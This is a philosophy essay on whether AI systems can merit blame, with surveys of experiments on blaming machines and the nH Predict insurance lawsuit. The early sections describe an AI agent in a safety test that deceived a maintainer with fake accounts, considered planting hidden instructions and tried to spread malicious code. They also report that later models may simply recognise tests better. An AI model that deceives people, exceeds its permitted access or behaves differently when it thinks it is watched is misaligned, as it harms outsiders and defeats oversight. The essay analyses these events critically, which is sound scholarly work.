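Tesber's lack of a desire not to kill people has to explain what it did. The lack alone isn't enough, because a rock lacks that desire too. Arpaly and Schroeder point out that crops may fail because the rains didn't come, but not because aliens failed to bring eternal life to Earth, although either event would have saved the crops. The difference is that the rains could easily have come. Similarly, Tesber's designers could easily have given it a desire not to kill people, and then it would have stopped. Altehenger and colleagues use the same condition to exclude toddlers and dogs, who couldn't easily have had such a desire.

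Under this condition, the driver who has never been able to grasp why other people matter would escape blame if he were so incapable that he couldn't easily have had the desire. The taxi would still be blameworthy, because someone could have programmed it better. This is odd, because how easily a programmer could have improved the taxi seems to matter more to what we think of the programmer than of the taxi. Altehenger and colleagues say it would be no disaster if some children and animals turned out to be blameworthy in their sense, so they could relax the condition. But they would then have to accept that a wolf that attacks a hiker may also show a lack of good will.

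Altehenger and colleagues have a better answer to Hakli and Mäkelä, who argue that robots can't be responsible because engineers gave them their characters, much as a manipulator might. They argue that Travis would be no less ruthless if a bad childhood or an evil neuroscientist had made him so, though that history might make it unfair to punish him. Talbert says much the same about the woman whom manipulators turn into a duplicate of Manson.

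Mythos 5 seems to lack good will in this sense, since the replays suggest that any desire it had not to harm people was too weak to affect what it did. It may not have been entirely indifferent, because an entirely indifferent agent wouldn't need to persuade itself that its victim was imaginary. Travis, for example, doesn't tell himself that the man in the lane is a dummy. But an agent can have some concern for people and still have much too little. Järviniemi and colleagues also found that models often attacked without considering real-world harm. Depending on the model, they mentioned it in only 11 to 57 per cent of the replays in which they attacked.

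If Altehenger and colleagues are right, the maintainer can fittingly judge that the agent was ruthless or dishonest and disapprove of what it did. Anthropic's own assessment may be such a judgment, unless the company used "dishonesty" only as a label for a type of behaviour. Altehenger and colleagues say that such blame can serve as protest, but they set resentment aside, and their argument doesn't show that it would be fitting. Nelkin's distinction between failing to respect someone and disrespecting him still applies, since an agent may lack the desire that would have protected the maintainer without having judged that the maintainer doesn't count.

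### Managing the machine

Strawson's objective attitude suggests that the maintainer should drop the resentment altogether and treat the agent as something for engineers to contain or retrain. Similarly, a man who has been arguing with a caller stops when he realises the voice is a recording. He may still be annoyed about the wasted time, but he no longer thinks anyone on the line was rude to him.

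Shoemaker's three kinds of responsibility can support this view. He connects attributability with what an agent cares about, answerability with the quality of her judgment, and accountability with her regard for other people. A machine would be exempt from all three if it had no cares of its own, couldn't make judgments and couldn't weigh anyone's interests.

The objection about cares is usually that a machine's values come from the people who designed and deployed it. But nobody gave Mythos 5 the aim of deceiving a maintainer. It arrived at deception as a means to the goal AISI gave it. Its dispositions did come from its training, but people's values also have outside causes. Anyone who thinks such causes disqualify machines has to explain why they don't disqualify Travis.

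The claim about judgment relies on a difference between explaining a result and justifying it. An engineer can trace the steps by which an AI system rejected a loan application without showing that it was right to. If a system offers only explanations of this kind, asking about the quality of its judgment makes no sense. It was easier to say that AI systems offer nothing more before language models began to produce arguments for their conclusions in ordinary words. When Järviniemi and colleagues gave Mythos 5 enough evidence and asked, it usually answered correctly that attacking would harm a real person. A sceptic may be right that producing a sentence that states a judgment isn't the same as judging, but then needs to say what else judging requires.

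The claim about regard is the strongest of the three. Nothing in the replays suggests that the maintainer's interests affected the decision to attack. But a callous person also shows no regard for his victim, and nobody exempts him from blame for that. An agent is exempt when it is *unable* to give other people's interests any weight. Mythos 5 could state that someone would suffer harm, but perhaps a psychopath could too. The dispute is over whether Mythos 5 could have treated that harm as a reason to stop.

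AISI's response to the incident didn't depend on an answer. Its staff began to restrict internet access and build monitoring that can stop an agent during a test. These measures manage the system, but the people who adopt them can still disapprove of what it did, just as a traffic engineer who redesigns a crossing can still resent the driver.

Tigard thinks people can hold machines responsible in some ways without supposing that they are fully responsible. He suggests that a system might learn morally from correction, and notes that courts fine corporations even though they are unlikely to respond with the right feelings. In related work he asks for technology that can recognise and respond to demands for an answer. The maintainer could then ask why the agent chose this project, and the answer might help engineers correct the agent.

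So a machine could take on the parts of responsibility that involve giving answers and changing its behaviour, even if it couldn't feel guilt. Asking it to do these things is useful, but could work equally well on a system that has never slighted anyone, so it doesn't give the maintainer a reason to resent the agent. If the case for the objective attitude succeeds, the maintainer's resentment was an understandable mistake about who was behind the accounts.

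### Judgments about reasons

Smith and Talbert would ask whether the agent's conduct reflected its judgments about what counts as a reason. Hubbs defends their approach against Shoemaker in *Answerability without Answers* (2013). He says you can scold and train a puppy that destroys your couch, but it makes no sense to demand a justification from it, as you could from him if he had destroyed the couch.

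A language model doesn't necessarily pass this test just because it can reply. Hubbs argues that a person can be answerable for an attitude even if he has no answer to give. A man might know that nothing supports his racist attitudes but still treat people insultingly because of them. Shoemaker's argument implies that it would be pointless to ask him for a justification he doesn't have. Hubbs thinks the question still applies to him, and that the honest answer is that he has no justification. If Hubbs is right, a system that can't explain itself might be answerable, while one that explains itself fluently might not be if what it says has nothing to do with why it acted.

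Hubbs takes a more useful test from the philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe. If you ask a man why he keeps sneezing, he might say that sneezing evolved to ward off germs. That names a benefit of sneezing but doesn't justify it, because he isn't sneezing in order to ward off germs. A woman who refuses bacon because she is allergic does so in order to avoid a reaction, so her answer can justify her choice.

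Training shapes a machine's behaviour somewhat as evolution shaped sneezing. Suppose a self-driving car brakes late because its training rewarded fast journeys. Its behaviour may serve the passengers' interest in getting home without the car representing their time as more important than a pedestrian's safety. If so, the car has made no judgment about the pedestrian. Altehenger and colleagues rely on desires to avoid claiming that AI systems can make judgments about reasons. Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson-King, whom they mention, go further in one respect. They argue that even decision-making algorithms can tend to treat some things as more important than others, and that people can fittingly resent an algorithm that shows too little concern for their group.

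Mythos 5 is a better candidate than the car. It chose means to its goal, changed its approach when someone objected, and wrote out considerations on both sides. In one replay, it noted that a real user was active in a discussion where it was thinking of planting hidden instructions. It reminded itself to be careful, then supposed that the situation was staged. This looks much like considering someone's interests and setting them aside. Talbert's reason for excluding animals is harder to apply to a system that can plan an attack and discuss whether it would be wrong.

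Järviniemi and colleagues also ran a larger set of 100 simulated scenarios, in which Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider 60 per cent of the time. When it held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model, tried 1 per cent of the time, and when it held back it mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or outside its task. If these statements reflect the models' actual reasons, Mythos 5 gave outsiders' interests little weight. We can infer less about Opus 5, because a system can keep to its task without caring about outsiders.

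Mythos 5 attacked even in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it separately, that an attack would harm a real person. On Smith's account, its attack could still imply a judgment that the maintainer's interests were unimportant. She treats the racist man's attitude as containing an implicit judgment about other people, even though he would reject that judgment if someone put it to him. Similarly, an agent that recognises that its attack will harm someone, and carries on, implies that the harm is not a good enough reason to stop.

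This argument works only if the same agent made both judgments. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's training may have carried over better to answering direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. If so, the answer and the attack may come from two separately trained habits, and the model may have no view of the maintainer that connects them. People have inconsistent habits too, but we can usually expect a person to recognize the conflict as his own when we point it out. It isn't clear that a model can take responsibility for both sides of such a conflict.

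So agents like Mythos 5 come closer than cars do to meeting Smith's and Talbert's conditions, but the evidence doesn't show that they meet them. If they did, then on Talbert's view the maintainer could fittingly resent the agent itself, and not only disapprove of it, even though the attack failed. The agent could also reply to the demand for justification that Smith finds in all blame, though its justifications in the replays were often bad.

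### An objection that needs no offender

The maintainer may not want to wait for philosophers to decide what a language model can judge. Edlich holds that conduct can be objectionable even if nobody is blameworthy for it. On that view, the maintainer can instead protest that nobody and nothing may use invented people to trick someone into approving an attack. The maintainer must then also object if a human security researcher does the same thing to another project, but need not hold any view about what Mythos 5 cares about.

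Edlich was considering human beings, whose behaviour is plainly conduct. If an agent's actions were mere events, like a rock falling, the maintainer would have nothing to object to. But something can act without being capable of ill will. The agent chose how to pursue its goal, and one of the means it chose was lying to a stranger. That seems enough to make its behaviour conduct, even if it isn't enough for blame.

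Edlich's suggestion that conduct is objectionable when it is open to criticism partly applies here too. Järviniemi and colleagues list 15 kinds of invalid justification and explain what is wrong with each. Nobody could do this for a rock, which draws no inferences. But people can also criticise a chess program's moves, and a bad move wrongs nobody. So the criticism has to be moral, and the obvious moral criticism of the agent is that it tried to get the maintainer's approval by deception. This criticism depends on what the agent did, not on whether anyone could have expected it to do better.

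I don't think calling a lie morally objectionable only renames the problem, because it doesn't have to imply that the liar has violated a duty, even if it seems to. If a young child invents a story to get a classmate into trouble, the classmate can object that nobody should treat him like that, even if the child is too young to have any duties. The classmate's claim not to be treated this way doesn't depend on the child's abilities.

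On this answer, the maintainer can still protest and ask for redress, but has no support for resenting the model. AISI and the code-sharing platform GitHub removed what the agent had left behind and notified the users it had dealt with. That may be all the redress the maintainer wants, but it would not satisfy someone who wants the liar to be sorry.

### The people who leave it running

On Hieronymi's account, wronging someone expresses a claim about them. Even if a machine can't express such a claim, the people responsible for it can, by leaving it running uncorrected after they learn what it does. The slight may then come from them. Hieronymi doesn't discuss machines, so this is an inference from her account.

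If the faulty brakes fail without warning, the pedestrian can name them as the cause of her injury, but there may be nobody to resent. But if a taxi company knows that the brakes are failing and keeps the car on the road to avoid losing fares, the company (though not the brakes) implies that her safety is worth less than a few days' income. Similarly, if a company knew that its agents created fake people to deceive maintainers and changed nothing, it would imply that treating maintainers this way is acceptable.

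This answer avoids every dispute about machine desires and judgments because it attributes the claim to people, who can certainly make one. It also explains why a malfunction may seem worse the second time, even if the machine does exactly the same thing. By then its operators have had a chance to object to it.

In the AISI case, the operators did object. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert and later described publicly how its own choices had contributed. It had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admitted it hadn't revisited that judgment quickly enough. Anthropic, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), said it was analysing the incident in depth, along with three others in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. If leaving the system uncorrected would have been the slight, these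 responses give the maintainer much less to resent. The maintainer could still ask why AISI had considered a risk to outsiders acceptable before the test, but that is a complaint about AISI's earlier decision.

This answer's main weakness is that it misidentifies the slight for many victims. The maintainer was angry about the fake accounts, not about a decision someone might make afterwards. If the operators correct the machine immediately, this answer implies that nobody ever slighted the maintainer, however elaborate the deception. A defender can accept this and add that the maintainer's anger was fitting only on the assumption that people were behind the accounts. The defender then returns to the objective attitude toward the machine itself, so the inference from Hieronymi supplements that view more than it competes with it.

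It can also be hard to tell whether anyone has corrected a machine. In the AISI researchers' tests, Anthropic's later models attacked less often than Mythos 5 but much more often suspected that their alignment was being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say whether the models have improved or only become better at recognising tests. On this answer, a sincere attempt at correction that fails is very different from no attempt, because what matters is how the operators are willing to let their system treat people. But operators don't show that they take the maintainer seriously if they announce a correction and then decline to find out whether it worked.

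## Whether blaming the machine spares the people behind it

A company whose AI agents deceive strangers would presumably prefer the strangers to be angry with the agents. The philosopher of technology Jan Wasserziehr, in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, thinks that people who treat AI systems as moral agents help such companies avoid responsibility, especially when the systems seem human. These people forget that an AI system is a tool, built by people with interests of their own, often commercial ones.

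Wasserziehr also denies that an AI system can be morally responsible. If he is right, blaming a machine is a mistake even when it lets nobody escape blame. But the worry that people will escape blame remains even if he is wrong. Suppose a self-driving car did slight a pedestrian by putting speed ahead of her safety. It might still be unwise for her to protest against the car if her neighbours would then lose interest in who gave it those priorities.

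In *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, Killoran and Park (2026) describe how institutions can exploit the blaming of machines. If a hospital's software recommends a harmful treatment, the hospital can say that the algorithm made the decision. That draws attention away from the people who chose the data, designed the software and decided to use it on patients.

The obvious reply is that the pedestrian can blame both the car and the company. At James Chaney's funeral, Dave Dennis said he blamed those who stood by as much as the killers, without excusing the killers. Similarly, the pedestrian can tell her neighbours that no car may treat people on foot like this, and that the company had no right to put this one on the road. The car may be unable to do anything with what she says, but the neighbours can complain to the company, refuse to ride in its cars or lobby the council.

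Killoran and Park agree with Wasserziehr that no AI system can be responsible, but they think public anger at one can help identify the people who are. If a nurse complains that the system wouldn't let her overrule it, for example, somebody must have designed or installed it that way. This is true, but her complaint will identify that person only if someone investigates it, and the institution best placed to do so may have the most to hide.

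So a protester can name both the machine and its makers. Whether people who blame machines usually do so is a question for experiments.

### Where the machine's share goes

The most direct evidence comes from Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), who asked 199 people in the United States to act as mock jurors. Each considered two of four cases involving generative AI: a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and the deletion of a business's files. The jurors first divided the fault, in percentages, among the victim, the company that ran the AI system, the person who used it and the system itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide it again among the other three.

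At first, 36 per cent of the jurors gave the AI system some of the fault in at least one of their cases. They disagreed about what to do with its share afterwards. Three jurors, for example, began with the same division of fault for the leaked manuscript and ended with different ones:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
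| Juror A afterwards | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Juror B afterwards | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Juror C afterwards | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Juror A gave the AI system's whole share of the blame to the company. Juror B divided it in proportion to the fault each party already had. Juror C blamed the company less than before and the victim much more.

Nguyen and colleagues say that blame "leaks" when it goes to the victim or the user instead of the company. If the company should take the AI system's whole share, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the system (73 per cent). If a proportional division like Juror B's is acceptable, it leaked in 26 of 95 (27 per cent). In half of those 26, the victim took more than a proportional share.

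These figures don't show that the AI system had been shielding the company. That would require a comparison group of jurors who never had the option of blaming the system. The percentages also had to add up to 100, so anyone who blamed the system had to give someone else less. In addition, 25 of the 97 answers concerned the kidnapping and the weight-loss plan, two stories the researchers designed so that the company did nothing to cause the harm. Jurors who moved the blame to the user in those cases may well have been right.

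One juror gave the AI system 65 per cent of the fault for deleting the files, and put no separate blame on the company because it "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Wasserziehr worries about this kind of reasoning. But another juror who blamed the system for the same deletion added that it could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it to.

The study also raises a problem for Wasserziehr's advice. When the researchers told jurors that they couldn't blame the AI system, which is roughly what he tells his readers, most of those who had blamed it gave at least part of its share of the blame to people who neither built nor ran it. Humanising the system may also matter less than he supposes. Jurors rated how far the AI systems they use in daily life can plan, control themselves and feel pleasure or pain, and these ratings had a correlation of only about 0.1 with the fault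 they gave the AI system.

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for everyone who carelessly runs or uses generative AI. Under this rule, a victim can collect her full damages from any defendant who was partly at fault, so she could still collect from the company if a jury put most of the blame on a user who couldn't pay. The rule wouldn't help if the jury put the blame on the victim herself.

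### Blaming both

Jurors have to divide fault because the court has to divide the damages. A protester doesn't, so her situation is closer to that of the participants in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023). Its three studies, with 1,153 participants in total, described an AI system that turned down a job applicant or judged that a hospital patient could wait. Participants rated separately, from 0 to 6, how much blame the system, its developer and the organisation using it deserved, so they could give all three the maximum.

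Lima and colleagues then sorted the participants by how they explained their ratings of the AI system. Those who stressed the machine's part in the decision blamed it about 1.8 points more than others did. They also blamed the developer about 0.3 points more, and the organisation about as much as everyone else did. Participants who said that software can't be blamed, if anything, blamed the developer slightly less. Lima and colleagues conclude that their findings don't support the fear that developers escape blame when people blame machines.

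Another of their analyses gives some reason for caution. Participants who never mentioned a developer or user when explaining their ratings blamed the machine more, and in the hospital studies they also tended to blame people less. These results are compatible, because a participant can blame the machine and still remember who made it. Developers seem to escape blame when people forget about them. The differences were small, though, and the researchers didn't assign anyone to blame the machine or refrain from blaming it, so they can't say whether blaming it makes people harder or easier on developers.

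In *Blame attribution in human-AI and human-only systems*, Franklin, Papakonstantinou and colleagues (2023) studied unprompted blame by analysing 563 tweets that blamed someone or something for well-known incidents, such as the death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber. The algorithm was the most common target, with 28 per cent of the blame, but the company (13 per cent), the government (12 per cent) and the wider system around them (11 per cent) together received more. The public as a whole evidently doesn't blame only the machine, but these percentages can't show whether the people who blamed the algorithm also blamed the company.

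### When nobody gets angry

A machine's involvement might instead leave people less angry with everyone. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, gave 513 people a story in which Jarvis treats a potato field with a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot that makes its own decisions. Participants thought the act about equally wrong in every version, but they blamed the robot somewhat less. Oddly, when the robot knew about the pollution, they blamed it less if people fell ill than if heavy rain happened to prevent any harm.

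Stuart and Kneer favour the explanation that once people have been hurt, participants look for a human who is really responsible. If so, serious harm would draw attention to the people behind the machine. But the researchers didn't ask how much blame the farming company deserved for what its robot did, so the missing blame may not have gone to anyone. The difference was also barely statistically significant.

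Lima and colleagues cite research by Yochanan Bigman and others showing that people feel less outrage when an algorithm discriminates than when a human does. People were also more likely to endorse stereotypes after an algorithm had made an unfair decision. In Lima and colleagues' own studies, participants blamed the developer and the organisation more if the AI system gave the applicant's or patient's sex or race as the reason for its decision, but blame for the system itself barely rose.

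This weakens the case for keeping quiet about the machine. If people tend not to be very bothered by an algorithm's discrimination, a victim who doesn't mention the algorithm won't necessarily make them angrier with its makers. She may have to convince them that the treatment was wrong before they will ask who is responsible for it.

Anger at machines can also spread to people who had nothing to do with them. Stedtler and Leventi (2025), in *Who is responsible?*, point out that many voice assistants have female voices and do work that people associate with women, and that journalists have called Amazon's Alexa "hysterical". They worry that people who get used to treating such machines as faulty women will treat women worse, a risk that they say needs more research. A protester can easily reduce this risk by criticising what the machine did and leaving out sexist insults.

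### A cost of protest

These studies can help measure the downsides of protest, which bear on whether the pedestrian should speak out against the car but not on whether the car slighted her. None of them can show whether a machine merits blame. Stuart and Kneer themselves say that people may be mistaken to blame robots, however willing they are to do it.

The experiments measure only indirectly whether blaming a machine spares the people behind it. Participants judged invented stories about strangers, and they gave ratings or percentages rather than protesting. A victim who speaks in public has more control over whom her listeners think about than a participant who moves a slider does.

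The pedestrian does have to avoid saying that the car *alone* was to blame. That claim would be false if the company knew how the car ranked speed and safety, whatever effect the claim had on the neighbours. The juror who excused the company because the system, not the company, had deleted the files made the same kind of mistake if the company could have stopped the deletion.

### The dispute over nH Predict

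In 2022, Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle. His insurer, UnitedHealthcare, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. Lokken's family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died, as the health insurance critic Wendell Potter (2026) recounts in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. In 2023, the families of Lokken and another patient sued the insurer's parent company, UnitedHealth Group, in a federal court in Minnesota.

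They allege that the company used an algorithm called nH Predict, instead of doctors, to decide when to stop paying. The algorithm compares each patient with about six million others in a database and predicts how many days of care the patient will need. According to the complaint, about 90 per cent of the denials that patients appealed were overturned, but only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. Because the patients who appeal may have unusually strong cases, the 90 per cent is not the algorithm's error rate, though people often quote it as such. Potter also reports that naviHealth, the subsidiary that built nH Predict, set a target in 2023 of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the predicted length, and that staff who missed it risked discipline.

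UnitedHealth Group denies that the nH Predict algorithm decides anything. In *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), its lawyers call the algorithm a "care support tool" that helps patients and staff plan. They say that naviHealth's care coordinators, about 2,000 people including nurses and physical therapists, can approve coverage but can't deny it, and that one of about 122 doctors reviews each case that might end in a denial.

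The court has thrown out several of the families' claims because federal law overrides them. It has let them argue that the company broke its contracts, because its plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. A magistrate judge's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) leaves open whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions, but it requires the company to identify the people who designed, developed and approved the algorithm, and the members of the internal AI Review Board that oversees it. The company doesn't have to hand over the algorithm's source code, data or rules.

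The judge also cited a Senate investigation that found the company's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This fits the families' account, but naviHealth's staff took over the reviews when the algorithm arrived, so we can't tell from the rise which of them was responsible. The case is still far from a verdict. The court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) of 1 September let the company amend its answer to the complaint and gave the families until 14 October to name their experts.

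Suppose a patient who lost her coverage in this way wants to protest. nH Predict itself is a poor target because, unlike the self-driving car that ranked speed above safety, it makes a forecast and doesn't rank anything. A prediction that she will need 19 days of care may be wrong, but it doesn't imply that her twentieth day matters less than its cost. If a manager turned the prediction into a limit and threatened staff who exceeded it, that conduct does imply something like this, and she can protest against it.

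The displacement objection would lead a patient to expect UnitedHealth to say that the algorithm decided, as Killoran and Park warn institutions do, but the company says that doctors made the decisions. If this is true, a patient who complains that an algorithm cut off her care is sparing the doctors who denied it. If it is false, she is right about the algorithm, and she should name the people who let it take the doctors' place.

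She doesn't have to wait for the court to find out which. She can tell other members of the plan that nobody should lose care because a predicted end date has arrived, and demand that UnitedHealth explain who made the decision. She can safely name the company, because on either account the company decided to stop paying. She should be more careful about naming employees. She has probably dealt with a care coordinator, who can't deny coverage if the company is right, and may be working to a target that someone else set if Potter is right. Nguyen and colleagues mention that Madeleine Elish calls this position the "moral crumple zone", because the human nearest to a machine tends to absorb blame that belongs higher up. If the patient directed all her anger at the coordinator, she would spare the people behind nH Predict as much as if she had blamed the algorithm.
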